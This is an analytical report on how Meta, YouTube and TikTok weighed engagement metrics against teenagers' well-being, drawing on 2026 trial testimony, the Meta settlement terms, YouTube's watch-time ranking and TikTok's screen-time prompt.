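Since 2021 Instagram has offered "Take a Break", which suggests a ten-minute pause once a session passes a set length. Mosseri testified in Oakland that fewer people used it than he had hoped, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

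Internal documents put teenagers' use of Instagram's Take a Break reminder at 1.8 percent. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* reports that Meta had said in a public blog post that more than 90 percent of those who turned it on kept it. Both figures can be true, since out of 1,000 teenagers, 18 might turn the reminder on and 16 or 17 of them keep it. Parents who read the blog post would not have learned about the 982 who never turned it on.

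George Volichenko, a data scientist who joined Instagram's mental well-being team in April 2022, told the jury that fewer than 0.165 percent of teenage users had turned on the break reminder and then taken a break. A later review put the figure at 0.2 percent, which he called a drop in the ocean. The jury also heard that Meta refused to turn the reminder on by default, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*.

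Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the same jury that such features were "designed to fail", and compared them to an air bag that the driver has to turn on before every trip (Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026)). The refusal to change the default is better evidence for his claim than low uptake is, because Meta could by then see how few people used the tool. Low uptake alone doesn't prove that anyone designed the reminder to fail, since people ignore most optional settings in most software. A reminder that works reduces time spent almost by definition, so it was bound to do badly in any test that judged features by minutes of use.

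Meta gave a different reason for allowing beauty filters. Some filters imitated the effects of cosmetic surgery, and Meta paused them after outsiders warned that they could harm girls. Lanier said that experts Meta had consulted agreed. Zuckerberg decided to allow the filters but not recommend them, and testified that a ban would have been "paternalistic". One employee, a mother of two teenage girls, wrote to him that she respected the decision but didn't think it was "the right call".

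| Proposal | Recorded cost or objection | Meta's first decision | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide like counts | Lower engagement and advertising revenue | Optional, 2021 | Hidden by default for teenagers under the 2026 settlement |
| Private accounts for all teenagers | 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year | No launch in 2020 | New users under 16 in 2021, all under 18 in 2024 |
| Break reminder on by default | None on record, though it would reduce time spent | Optional, 2021 | On by default with teen accounts, 2024 |
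| Ban cosmetic-surgery filters | Free expression | Allowed but not recommended | Meta closed all outside developers' filters in January 2025, and the settlement bars some filters for teenagers |

Meta made two of these changes before any jury had ruled against it, which suggests that it could change without a verdict. But it was already under pressure when it introduced teen accounts, about a year after 29 state attorneys general had sued.

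### Béjar's evidence

Béjar worked on safety at Facebook until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. In 2021 he helped run a survey of users' experiences in the previous week. About 13 percent of those aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram. He emailed the results to Zuckerberg, Mosseri and other executives that October and described them to a Senate subcommittee in November 2023.

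Meta's public safety reports instead measured how often people saw posts that broke the company's rules. A message can distress a 14-year-old without breaking any rule, so Meta's figures could be accurate and look reassuring while the survey results looked alarming. Surveys have weaknesses too, since people interpret a phrase like "unwanted advance" differently, but it is hard to see how else a company could measure this kind of harm.

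In Los Angeles, Mosseri testified that Instagram had moved nine employees to its well-being team in 2019. California Insider reported that Béjar called the team "tragically understaffed" and said managers often moved its members to higher-priority work. In Oakland, he described his colleagues as qualified people whom he respected, and said that none of the risks they worked on had been solved.

Béjar also testified there that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 and consistently put profit ahead of safety. According to the headline of *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026), Meta also tied pay to keeping children online. If so, the bonus preserved a target that the company had officially dropped. That wouldn't necessarily contradict Zuckerberg, since a company can pay people for daily users or return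 visits without setting a goal for minutes. Béjar left in 2021, so he is a better witness to the reviews of that period than to the system Meta introduced for 2026.

### Who was allowed to see the research

After Haugen's disclosures in 2021, Instagram moved its sensitive research on teenagers into one team and reduced other employees' access to it. Mosseri confirmed this in Oakland but denied wanting to hide anything. The Jerusalem Post reports that he said he couldn't think of any time he had "encouraged people to bring less information to me".

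A company that has just had a leak has an obvious reason to restrict access to its research. But if the engineers who build notifications no longer see what researchers find about sleep, a warning has fewer ways to reach anyone who could act on it, even if Mosseri sees everything.

In October 2025 Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain communications. She found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised its researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's legal exposure. Meta replied that these were routine conversations between lawyers and clients, and that it had not deleted any research findings.

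Lawyers have legitimate reasons to edit research. They may ask a researcher not to write "Instagram causes depression" when the survey shows only a correlation. But the same edit also reduces what an executive, or later a jury, can learn from the report. Drafts are needed to tell whether an edit was meant to correct a claim or to hide a finding. According to Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, the trial had begun to produce testimony on how lawyers handled research about young users, but the Oakland settlement will leave much of that record only partly visible.

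One exhibit bears more directly on profit-seeking. Jurors saw it during testimony by Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, and it included a passage about how Meta responds to regulators: "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine" (Fortune (2026)). The next sentence began with the point that Meta sometimes does comply. In the passage, a fine is one possible cost among several, as the theory of deliberate profit-seeking predicts. But the passage concerns regulation in general and doesn't establish that anyone made that calculation about teenagers.

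### How strong the evidence of harm is

Zuckerberg testified that existing research "has not shown" that social media causes worse mental health in young people. Many outside researchers would accept a version of that claim. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being, a very weak correlation of about 0.06. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

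That same year, the US Surgeon General warned that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media have double the risk of poor mental health. The finding doesn't show that social media causes poor mental health, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time on it.

Parker Huston, a pediatric psychologist and the state's expert in Tennessee, conceded that there wasn't enough research for him to conclude that infinite scroll or push notifications, taken alone, harm teenagers' mental health. He was "not saying there's zero" evidence, and he expected to know more within a year. He also said he would laugh at a teenager who complained that push notifications had made them unhappy, though teenagers do tell him they can't put their phones down.

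Experiments can separate cause from correlation, and Meta ran one in 2020, known internally as Project Mercury. According to the plaintiffs' brief, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and said the method was flawed. The study wasn't about teenagers on Instagram, and people who know they have given up an app may report feeling better because they expect to. But if Meta believed the evidence was inconclusive, it had a good reason to run a better study.

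Averages can also hide harm to a small share of a group. If heavy use seriously hurt 2 percent of 10 million teenagers, that would be 200,000 people, but the average for the whole group would barely change.

Some harms are outside this dispute. Staff who recommended private accounts wanted to stop adults from contacting children, which is a risk whether or not Instagram causes depression in teenagers. An internal "youth empathy" document listed disrupted sleep among the "known negative effects" of more screen time. Scientific doubt is therefore a fair defense of Meta's slowness to act on like counts, but a poor defense of its slowness on private accounts.

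### The verdicts

The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old called Kaley, who said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Her lawyers said her highest recorded use of Instagram in one day was 16 hours. Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, blamed a difficult home life that began before she used either app. The jury found both companies negligent in designing their products and awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owed $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. Meta is appealing.

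New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law. Jurors watched a recorded deposition in which Zuckerberg answered questions about what Meta knew from its research on young users and how it responded (Lee, 2026). After deliberating for a day, they found that Meta had misled consumers and endangered young users, and ordered it to pay $375 million (TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*). In August the court also ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people. Meta is challenging both orders.

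Neither sum is large for Meta. The Los Angeles award matters mainly because thousands of similar claims are pending. If 5,000 plaintiffs each won $4.2 million from Meta, the total would be $21 billion, although many would presumably lose or settle for less.

### The August settlement

The Oakland trial began in August with claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. The states argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. On August 26, less than ten days into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and separately with Texas for more than $1 billion (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

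The main agreement takes the form of a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce. Teenagers under 18 in the participating states get:

- a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- muted notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., except for direct messages
- a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling
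- hidden like and reaction counts by default
- the option of a feed that isn't personalized
- the option of turning off autoplay

Meta must also block filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. Within a year, it must distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy.

Several of these terms turn an optional tool into a default, which addresses Béjar's complaint about air bags. But neither Rossini nor *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes a term that changes what the default feed ranks for or restricts the goals or bonuses Meta gives its staff. A teenager who wants a feed without personalization has to opt in, and the evidence on like counts suggests that few will.

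The two-hour limit caps time on the apps without changing the target of increasing it. Someone who would have spent three hours now spends two, but the limit doesn't affect someone who spends 50 minutes, and Meta still benefits if that rises to 60. Instagram projected that its average user would spend 46 minutes a day in 2026, well under half the limit. Teenagers may use the apps more than adults do, and the limit also counts time on Facebook, but it will mostly affect heavy users. They are also the people most likely to be in trouble, so this is a real benefit. The limit would have cut Kaley's 16-hour day on the apps to two hours.

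Béjar accepts that the settlement is a "significant milestone" but objects that it lets Meta define harm and doesn't change recommendations. He told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, that two hours of cigarettes a day would still be bad for you. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, similarly told Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, that the deal doesn't disrupt personalization, which she considers the main driver of Meta's business. Jennifer King of Stanford University noted that infinite scroll also remains, though the 15-minute prompts will interrupt it.

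James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, a children's media advocacy group, took the deal as proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". The timing fits his view, since Meta settled within days of facing a jury and a very large claim. But the settlement is small relative to Meta's revenue. Spread over ten years, $17 billion is about 1 percent of the revenue Meta expects, and Meta told investors that the settlement would not change its financial guidance beyond one quarterly expense.

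The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, defended the settlement's terms as "fundamental changes" that Meta would have to make within months (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, thought the settlement was weak (Fortune, 2026). He had already won larger penalties relative to his state's size.

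### If rivals accept the same limits

On the day of the settlement, Meta argued in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". A company that fears losing them has a reason not to impose restrictions alone, and the judgment includes a section on "Industry-Wide Adoption" meant to address this.

Suppose a group of teenagers spends 100 hours a week on each of two apps. A daily limit removes 30 hours from the app that sets it, and 20 of those hours go to the other app if it has no limit. If only one app sets a limit, its use falls to 70 hours, use of the other rises to 120, and the total falls from 200 to 190. If both set limits, each has 70 hours and the total falls to 140. In this example, a joint limit reduces total use by six times as much, and neither app gains hours from the other.

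However, the rival has no reason to join voluntarily, because it gets 120 hours if it stays out and 70 if it joins. In the earlier example of six teams choosing a metric, each team gained by following the others, but here someone has to make staying out worse for the rival than joining.

Under the judgment, rivals could join by reaching a similar settlement with the states, becoming subject to a law with equivalent obligations, or complying voluntarily and verifiably. If they do, Meta must tighten the daily limit, extend the overnight block and pay roughly $5 billion more. California can count on about $154 million a year, or about $1.5 billion over the decade, and could receive up to $2.2 billion if rivals join (PPC Land). Bansal and Hendrix list the rivals as TikTok, YouTube and Snap, while AEI and Rossini mention only TikTok and YouTube.

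If the rivals refuse, Meta keeps the $5 billion, and its commitment to the time limit and overnight block lasts five years instead of ten. Meta gains something either way. It has urged TikTok and YouTube to join, which makes sense if it expects to lose many teenagers to them. But the clause doesn't require Meta to persuade anyone, and a company that cared mostly about the money would be content if they refused.

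Other clauses keep the terms equal. If a state gives a rival a more favorable deal on comparable claims, it must adjust Meta's terms to match. If Meta accepts stricter terms with one state, all the states get them within 30 days. The second rule protects states that negotiated less well, but it also makes Meta less likely to concede more, because any concession would apply almost nationwide.

A new competitor could also undo the arrangement. The condition of industry-wide adoption could lapse if a similar app attracted at least 5 million teenagers for at least 30 minutes a day over four months. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, called the settlement a "Trojan horse" that steers the industry towards regulating itself and creates barriers for platforms that don't depend on engagement. He spoke a day after the announcement and stressed that he had spent only an hour on the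 text. The clause on newcomers seems narrower than he feared, since an app that people use for ten minutes a day wouldn't trigger it. His worry about self-regulation is harder to dismiss, because the states' success now depends partly on rules that Meta helped to write.

Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, saw the arrangement as a "clear off-ramp" for Google and TikTok from the states' lawsuits, at a cost of about $5.3 billion. Other critics have called it "regulatory capture via litigation" or argued that constitutional free speech protections would prevent a legislature from imposing some of the same changes.

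### The auditor

A committee of up to six attorney general offices will represent the states and agree with Meta on an independent auditor. The auditor can question staff, inspect systems and read raw data and internal documents. If it finds a "material weakness", Meta has to write a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are "non-binding", and it will review Meta's compliance annually for only five of the agreement's ten years.

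Lawrence said he could see no monitoring of Meta's internal data. The auditor's access to raw data partly addresses this, but the auditor's job is to check whether Meta has carried out the agreement. An auditor could confirm that like counts are hidden and the two-hour limit works without checking whether teenagers sleep better. Béjar wants the agreement to include "effectiveness obligations", with someone other than Meta measuring the harm young people experience. Meta has also agreed to set up an independent research foundation, which could do some of this measurement if it gets the data and stays independent.

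Parents probably won't see the results of the audits. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. The auditor could therefore tell six attorneys general about a problem, and the public would learn of it only through another lawsuit or leak.

Meta's first guaranteed payment was due by September 26, 2026, and the next is due on January 15, 2027. But no state receives money until a court has entered that state's judgment. Meta's one-year period for its age checks runs well into 2027. As of early December 2026, there is little public evidence of how many of the new limits teenagers have on their phones.

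## YouTube and watch time

Google's video site, YouTube, explained publicly in 2012 why it wanted people to watch for longer, whereas Meta's leaders have played down time spent as a goal. Until then, YouTube's software had recommended videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and suggestive pictures, which YouTube called "cleavage thumbnails". Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* gives an example from the engineer Cristos Goodrow. Someone looking for footage of a famous punch clicks on several videos that each show a man in his living room talking about the punch, and the software counts every click as a success.

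According to Corby-Tuech's *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders in September 2011 to propose watch time as the goal. YouTube switched its recommendations to watch time on March 15, 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 percent, as it disclosed in 2021. Although YouTube had been trying to raise views, it kept the change and extended it to search later in 2012. So the company replaced a bad proxy about six months after Goodrow's email, helped by the fact that watch time was also good for business.

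### A billion hours a day

In the fall of 2012, YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* puts that at about 20 percent of all the time people spent watching television. Viewers were then watching about 4 billion hours a month on YouTube, or about 130 million a day, so the goal was more than seven times the existing level.

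Susan Wojcicki, who took over YouTube in 2014 when it was a third of the way to its watch-time goal, said the goal gave its engineers "a North Star". Bloomberg's 2019 investigation, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, quotes the remark. Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, which summarizes a book by the investor John Doerr, reports that the team sometimes accepted a short-term loss of watch time but never made a decision without first calculating the effect. In 2016 it made about 150 small changes, each raising watch time by roughly 0.2 percent, for a compounded gain of about 35 percent (1.002¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.35).

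YouTube reached the goal that October. In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow (2017) wrote that the milestone "represents the enjoyment" of the videos people make. That sounds like surrogation, though company announcements often do.

### How the software predicted watch time

From 2015, YouTube's recommendations used a neural network that Paul Covington and two Google colleagues described in a 2016 paper. One part picked candidate videos and another ranked them. The ranking was designed to maximize expected watch time for each video shown (hardikp, 2017, *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)*). The engineers then judged changes by watch time in A/B tests.

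They trained the ranking model on past showings, some of which had led to a click. In ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, every example counts equally and the model learns the odds of a click. YouTube instead weighted each clicked example by how long the person watched, according to acolyer (2016), in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*. Unclicked examples got a weight of one. The model therefore learned

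odds = total minutes watched ÷ number of showings without a click

Most showings don't lead to a click, so this is close to the average number of minutes watched per showing. Here are three invented videos, each shown 1,000 times:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 ÷ 900 = 0.06 |
| Actual fight footage | 40 | 6 | 240 | 240 ÷ 960 = 0.25 |
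| False cancer cure | 30 | 20 | 600 | 600 ÷ 970 = 0.62 |

A system that ranked by clicks would put the video with the misleading thumbnail first. Ranking by watch time puts it last, as YouTube wanted, but puts the video promoting the false cancer cure first. The formula has no term for whether a video is true or whether people are glad they watched it.

At a conference in 2017, someone asked Covington how the engineers chose their target. He called it a product decision: "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric". The product team chose the target, though the engineers knew best what the formula left out.

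### What staff proposed

Bloomberg spoke to more than 20 people who worked at YouTube or had recently left. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, was one of the few who agreed to be named. Before leaving in 2016, Zunger proposed that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. The proposal went to the head of YouTube policy, and the company turned it down.

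In February 2018, a video calling the victims of a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, "crisis actors" went viral on YouTube's trending page. According to one person's account, policy staff suggested limiting the page's recommendations to vetted news sources, but management refused. The person didn't know why, but said YouTube was then trying to increase viewing time for news.

Around the same time, an employee grouped videos from the "alt-right", a far-right movement, into a hypothetical category to show how popular they were. The category ranked alongside music, sports and gaming in engagement. Someone familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing the experiment, so this warning may never have reached executives. A former executive also said that YouTube's lawyers had told staff outside the moderation teams not to search for troubling videos, because knowing about them could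 weaken the company's legal protection. If that is right, YouTube had a legal reason to prevent warnings as well as to ignore them.

YouTube staff who raised concerns said the usual answer amounted to "Don't rock the boat". A spokeswoman denied that YouTube put engagement above everything else. She said the company had spent two years working on its content problems and had made more than 30 policy updates in 2018.

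Most of these accounts are anonymous, and people who quit over an issue are likely to remember their managers' answers unkindly. Zunger's account is the most reliable, because YouTube later did roughly what he had proposed. One former senior manager gave a less sinister explanation than greed: "We were so in the weeds trying to hit our goals". This resembles Merton's goal displacement, but it excuses YouTube's conduct before October 2016 better than its conduct afterward, when it had already hit its goal.

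A plan called Project Bean shows how much engagement still mattered to managers a year later. They wanted to pay video creators according to how many people watched and for how long, even if no ads ran on their videos. Wojcicki presented the plan to Google's leaders in October 2017, and her boss, Sundar Pichai, turned it down. Two people said that Pichai worried, among other things, about feeding people more of what they already believed. Another said the plan would have made payments too complicated.

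### Satisfaction surveys

YouTube began adding measures of satisfaction to its recommendations in 2016, including likes, dislikes, shares and surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube calls the result "valued watchtime", which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five. Someone who watches a two-star video for 30 minutes, a four-star video for 20 and a five-star video for 10 has a watch time of 60 minutes and a valued watchtime of 30. A model predicts the ratings of people who don't answer the surveys.

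This is an improvement on counting all minutes equally, and it would identify much of the viewing that people regret. It does much less about falsehoods, because people who choose to watch a conspiracy theorist usually like what they see. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, quote the researcher Becca Lewis on Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. YouTube later conceded that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

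### When advertisers left

In March 2017, large advertisers began to withdraw from YouTube after learning that their ads were running beside extremist videos. YouTube responded by removing ads from videos it considered questionable, and some channels lost millions of dollars. Some of these channels complained that they had posted nothing objectionable.

The boycott changed where advertisements ran, but there is little sign that it changed what YouTube recommended. Advertisers mainly want to keep their own advertisements off offensive videos, and YouTube can do that while still recommending the videos to millions of people. In November 2017 the company went further and stopped running advertisements on thousands of channels or removed them from the site. Bloomberg attributed this mainly to news coverage of disturbing videos aimed at children, although the boycott was still going on.

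However, the boycott may have made later changes cheaper. Once a video carries no advertisements, YouTube earns no advertising revenue by recommending it, and the viewer could have watched a video that does carry them. Goodrow made this argument in 2021, by which time the company had an interest in making it, and called each view of a borderline video a "lost opportunity to monetize".

### The 2019 demotion

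On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would begin recommending two kinds of videos less often: "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and harmful misinformation, such as false cures for serious illnesses. People could still find the videos by searching, and YouTube could still recommend them to subscribers. Human evaluators rate videos using public guidelines, and software learns from their ratings which other videos to recommend less often. YouTube said the change would affect less than 1 percent of its content and would start with a small set of videos in the United States.

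The change had taken six months of technical work, TribLive reported, so the work must have begun around the middle of 2018, a few months after the Parkland video and more than a year after the boycott started. Fortune (2019) noted that the announcement seemed to be a response to a BuzzFeed investigation, which had just found YouTube still recommending conspiracy videos to people who searched for news. The investigation may have affected the date of the announcement, but it was published too late to have prompted the work.

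| Change | Date | What came before it | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction measures | From 2016 | The final push for a billion hours | Supplemented watch time |
| Advertisements removed from questionable videos | 2017 | Advertisers' withdrawal | None |
| Thousands of channels cut off | November 2017 | News coverage of children's videos, and the continuing boycott | None |
| Established news outlets featured | July 2018 | The Parkland video | An exception for news |
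| Borderline videos demoted | January 2019 | Two years of bad publicity and six months of engineering | An exception for under 1 percent of content |

Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that by June 2019, views of these videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50 percent in the United States. That December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported an average 70 percent drop in the time Americans spent watching them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. This drop followed more than 30 changes and was measured by comparing four weeks in September and October with January.

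The 70 percent cut in borderline viewing from recommendations is YouTube's own figure, and it leaves out viewing that began with a search, a subscription or a link from another site. If Americans had watched 10 million hours of borderline video in January, half of it through the recommendations the figure covers, a 70 percent cut would remove 3.5 million hours, or 35 percent of the total. The figure also depends on YouTube's software recognizing borderline videos.

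Demoting borderline videos probably reduced watch time only slightly. YouTube said these videos made up a fraction of 1 percent of what Americans watched, less than meditation videos did. After YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos earlier, total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. If managers turned Zunger down in 2016 because they feared losing viewers, they may have overestimated the loss.

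### Did recommendations lead people to extremes?

YouTube says that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views than others, and that it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. But averages don't measure the reach of the most successful channels. Moonshot CVE, a firm that studies extremism, found that fewer than 20 channels spreading falsehoods about vaccines had reached more than 170 million viewers.

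Outside researchers disagree about how much the recommendations were to blame. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), collected about 331,000 videos from 349 channels and tracked the people who commented on them. Over the years, many commenters moved from milder channels to alt-right ones. The comments don't show whether recommendations caused this, and most viewers never comment. In 2019, the researchers also used a program to follow YouTube's recommendations. It could easily get from the mildest channels to somewhat more extreme ones, but it reached alt-right channels only through channel recommendations, not video recommendations. The program had no viewing history, so it did not get the personalized recommendations that real users see.

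Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021). They found no evidence that recommendations systematically led people to far-right videos. People who watched such videos tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web. This is the best evidence in YouTube's favor, because most of the study period came before the demotion. However, the records cover desktop computers but not phones.

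Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans watched in the second half of 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial or gender resentment, and they usually subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. The study is often cited against the idea that YouTube radicalizes people, but its data were collected more than a year after the demotion, so they don't show whether the software of 2016 was harmless or YouTube had fixed it by 2020.

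None of these studies settles whether YouTube should have acted sooner against false medical advice, which can hurt people who have no interest in politics.

### Autoplay and sleep

Internal documents unsealed in 2026 in the federal lawsuits over social media concern a different harm, one that the demotion did not address. In 2015 YouTube introduced autoplay, which starts another video when one ends, and turned it on by default. Watch time rose by 8 percent on desktop computers and 4 percent overall, according to *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026). The overall increase was 20 times the team's typical improvement of 0.2 percent, and executives called autoplay "the single most impactful launch in YouTube history".

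Autoplay's share of YouTube watch time roughly doubled at night. The Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026) quotes a February 2018 internal presentation, which concluded that limiting autoplay at night "could result in sleep savings". According to documents for a 2019 strategy meeting, about 7 percent of teenagers on YouTube watched past midnight on school nights. About 13 percent of the young users surveyed regretted how long they had stayed, and 30 percent said YouTube had cut into their sleep. The same documents included a goal to "increase habitual users" and an acknowledgment that more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with users' well-being.

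YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17 in 2021, three years after the presentation. The delay is a clearer case of lock-in than the borderline videos, because the company had its own evidence and a simple remedy. Even so, staff described the switch for turning autoplay back on as "very prominent", while most of YouTube's tools for limiting viewing were hard to find in its settings.

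Some of the most quoted exhibits are weaker evidence than they look. The Tech Oversight Project's *YouTube* (2026), a campaign group's selection of the documents, highlights a 2012 line that the "goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction". The line comes from one employee's notes on an app for video makers. A 2018 presentation on an "addiction cycle" was a review of outside research, and its harshest passages report what those researchers thought of YouTube. In 2021 a team passed over a feature to help people fall asleep because its "ROI" (return on investment) was lower than that of other projects. The group reads this as putting profit before children's sleep, but the comment appears in a plan for well-being features, so the team may have meant that other features would help users more for the same effort.

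A 2024 draft on teenagers' well-being said that its writers didn't know whether YouTube's break and bedtime reminders worked "(and haven't looked too deeply)". This is harder to explain away, because a company that could measure a 0.2 percent change in watch time could have found out whether the reminders worked.

### What YouTube optimizes in 2026

Goodrow told a Los Angeles jury that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time" but to give people "the most value" (Channels TV, *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction*, 2026). The jury later found Google negligent. YouTube appealed the verdict in July, arguing that it isn't a social media platform (Huamani, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*, 2026).

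In September Todd Beaupré, who runs growth and discovery at YouTube, gave the fullest recent account of how it recommends videos. According to PPC Land's summary, he said the objective is long-term user value, judged by whether people come back and feel that their time was worthwhile. The ranking combines several measures, whose weights vary with the person, the moment and the device. For example, time spent may count for more on a television, and a like or dislike for more on a phone. "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable," he said. The interviewer was a YouTube employee, and Beaupré gave no figures for the weights.

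If that account is accurate, YouTube has replaced watch time as the formal objective of its recommendations. But Beaupré also said the company would not have launched a recent homepage redesign if it had reduced viewership, so viewership still limits which changes the company makes. Return visits are also an uncertain sign of value, since in Kleinberg and colleagues' model people keep coming back as long as they get any benefit.

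Video makers still have strong reasons to pursue watch time. When they test two titles for a video, YouTube picks the winner by watch time per showing, the quantity that Covington's network predicted a decade ago. From February 2027, new channels will need 8,000 hours of watch time or 20 million views of short videos, double the previous requirement, to join the program that shares advertising revenue.

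## TikTok and the European Union's Digital Services Act

Instagram's break reminder had little effect because few teenagers turned it on. TikTok, the short-video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, turned on a similar prompt for teenagers by default, but that also had little effect. TikTok's staff measured the effect and left the prompt unchanged, according to internal documents in lawsuits by US states. The European Union has since used its Digital Services Act to challenge TikTok's screen-time tools and how it selects videos for users' feeds.

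### What TikTok knew about compulsive use

Many of the documents became public by accident. In October 2024, after a joint investigation of more than two years, Kentucky and other states sued TikTok and redacted the passages that quoted internal material. Kentucky's redactions were faulty, and a local radio station recovered the text by copying and pasting it. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) described the recovered text, although a judge had by then sealed the complaint.

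TikTok's research linked compulsive use to anxiety and to losses of memory, analytical skill and empathy. This correlation doesn't show that the app caused the losses. But staff also knew that compulsive use interfered with sleep and schoolwork. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office published an internal TikTok remark that this compulsive use was "rampant" on the app.

Kentucky's lawyers drew too strong a conclusion from one of the figures. TikTok had determined that people form a habit after watching 260 videos. The lawyers concluded that an average user is "likely to become addicted" in under 35 minutes, since 260 videos of 8 seconds each take 34 minutes and 40 seconds. But a habit isn't necessarily an addiction, and 8 seconds was the lawyers' example of how short a video can be. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos would take more than two hours.

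The evidence on repeated sad content is more direct. In 2020, employees warned in a safety presentation that the app could serve potentially harmful content very quickly. Staff also tried the app with test accounts. One employee followed several accounts devoted to pain and sadness, and within 20 minutes was in what the company called a "filter bubble" of negative videos. The employee, who had been in high spirits, reported feeling sadder.

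TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, objected that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. This is a fair objection to the quotations, since one employee's remark may not reflect company policy, but a weaker one to the results of TikTok's own experiments.

### The 60-minute prompt

In 2023 TikTok began setting a daily limit of 60 minutes on the accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds. When the hour was up, they could enter a passcode and keep using the app.

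TikTok judged its screen-time prompt by three measures, none of which was a reduction in screen time, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". In a test, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or about 1.4 percent. One project manager said, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily users and retention.

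TikTok planned to "revisit the design" of the prompt if it cut teenagers' use by more than 10 percent. A cut of exactly 10 percent would have left average use at about 98 minutes, still far above the 60 minutes in the prompt. In effect, the threshold protected screen time from a tool meant to limit it. A company might reasonably review any feature with a surprisingly large effect, but Kentucky's officials say that TikTok did nothing to strengthen the prompt after learning how small its effect was.

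TikTok could benefit from the prompt even if teenagers ignored it. An executive said a similar tool, videos suggesting a break, gave the company "a good talking point" with policymakers but was "not altogether effective". Surrogation explains this poorly because staff had measured the gap between offering a tool and reducing use. Deliberate profit-seeking fits better, although the published excerpts don't show how much revenue TikTok would have lost with a stronger prompt.

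### Users left out of a safety change

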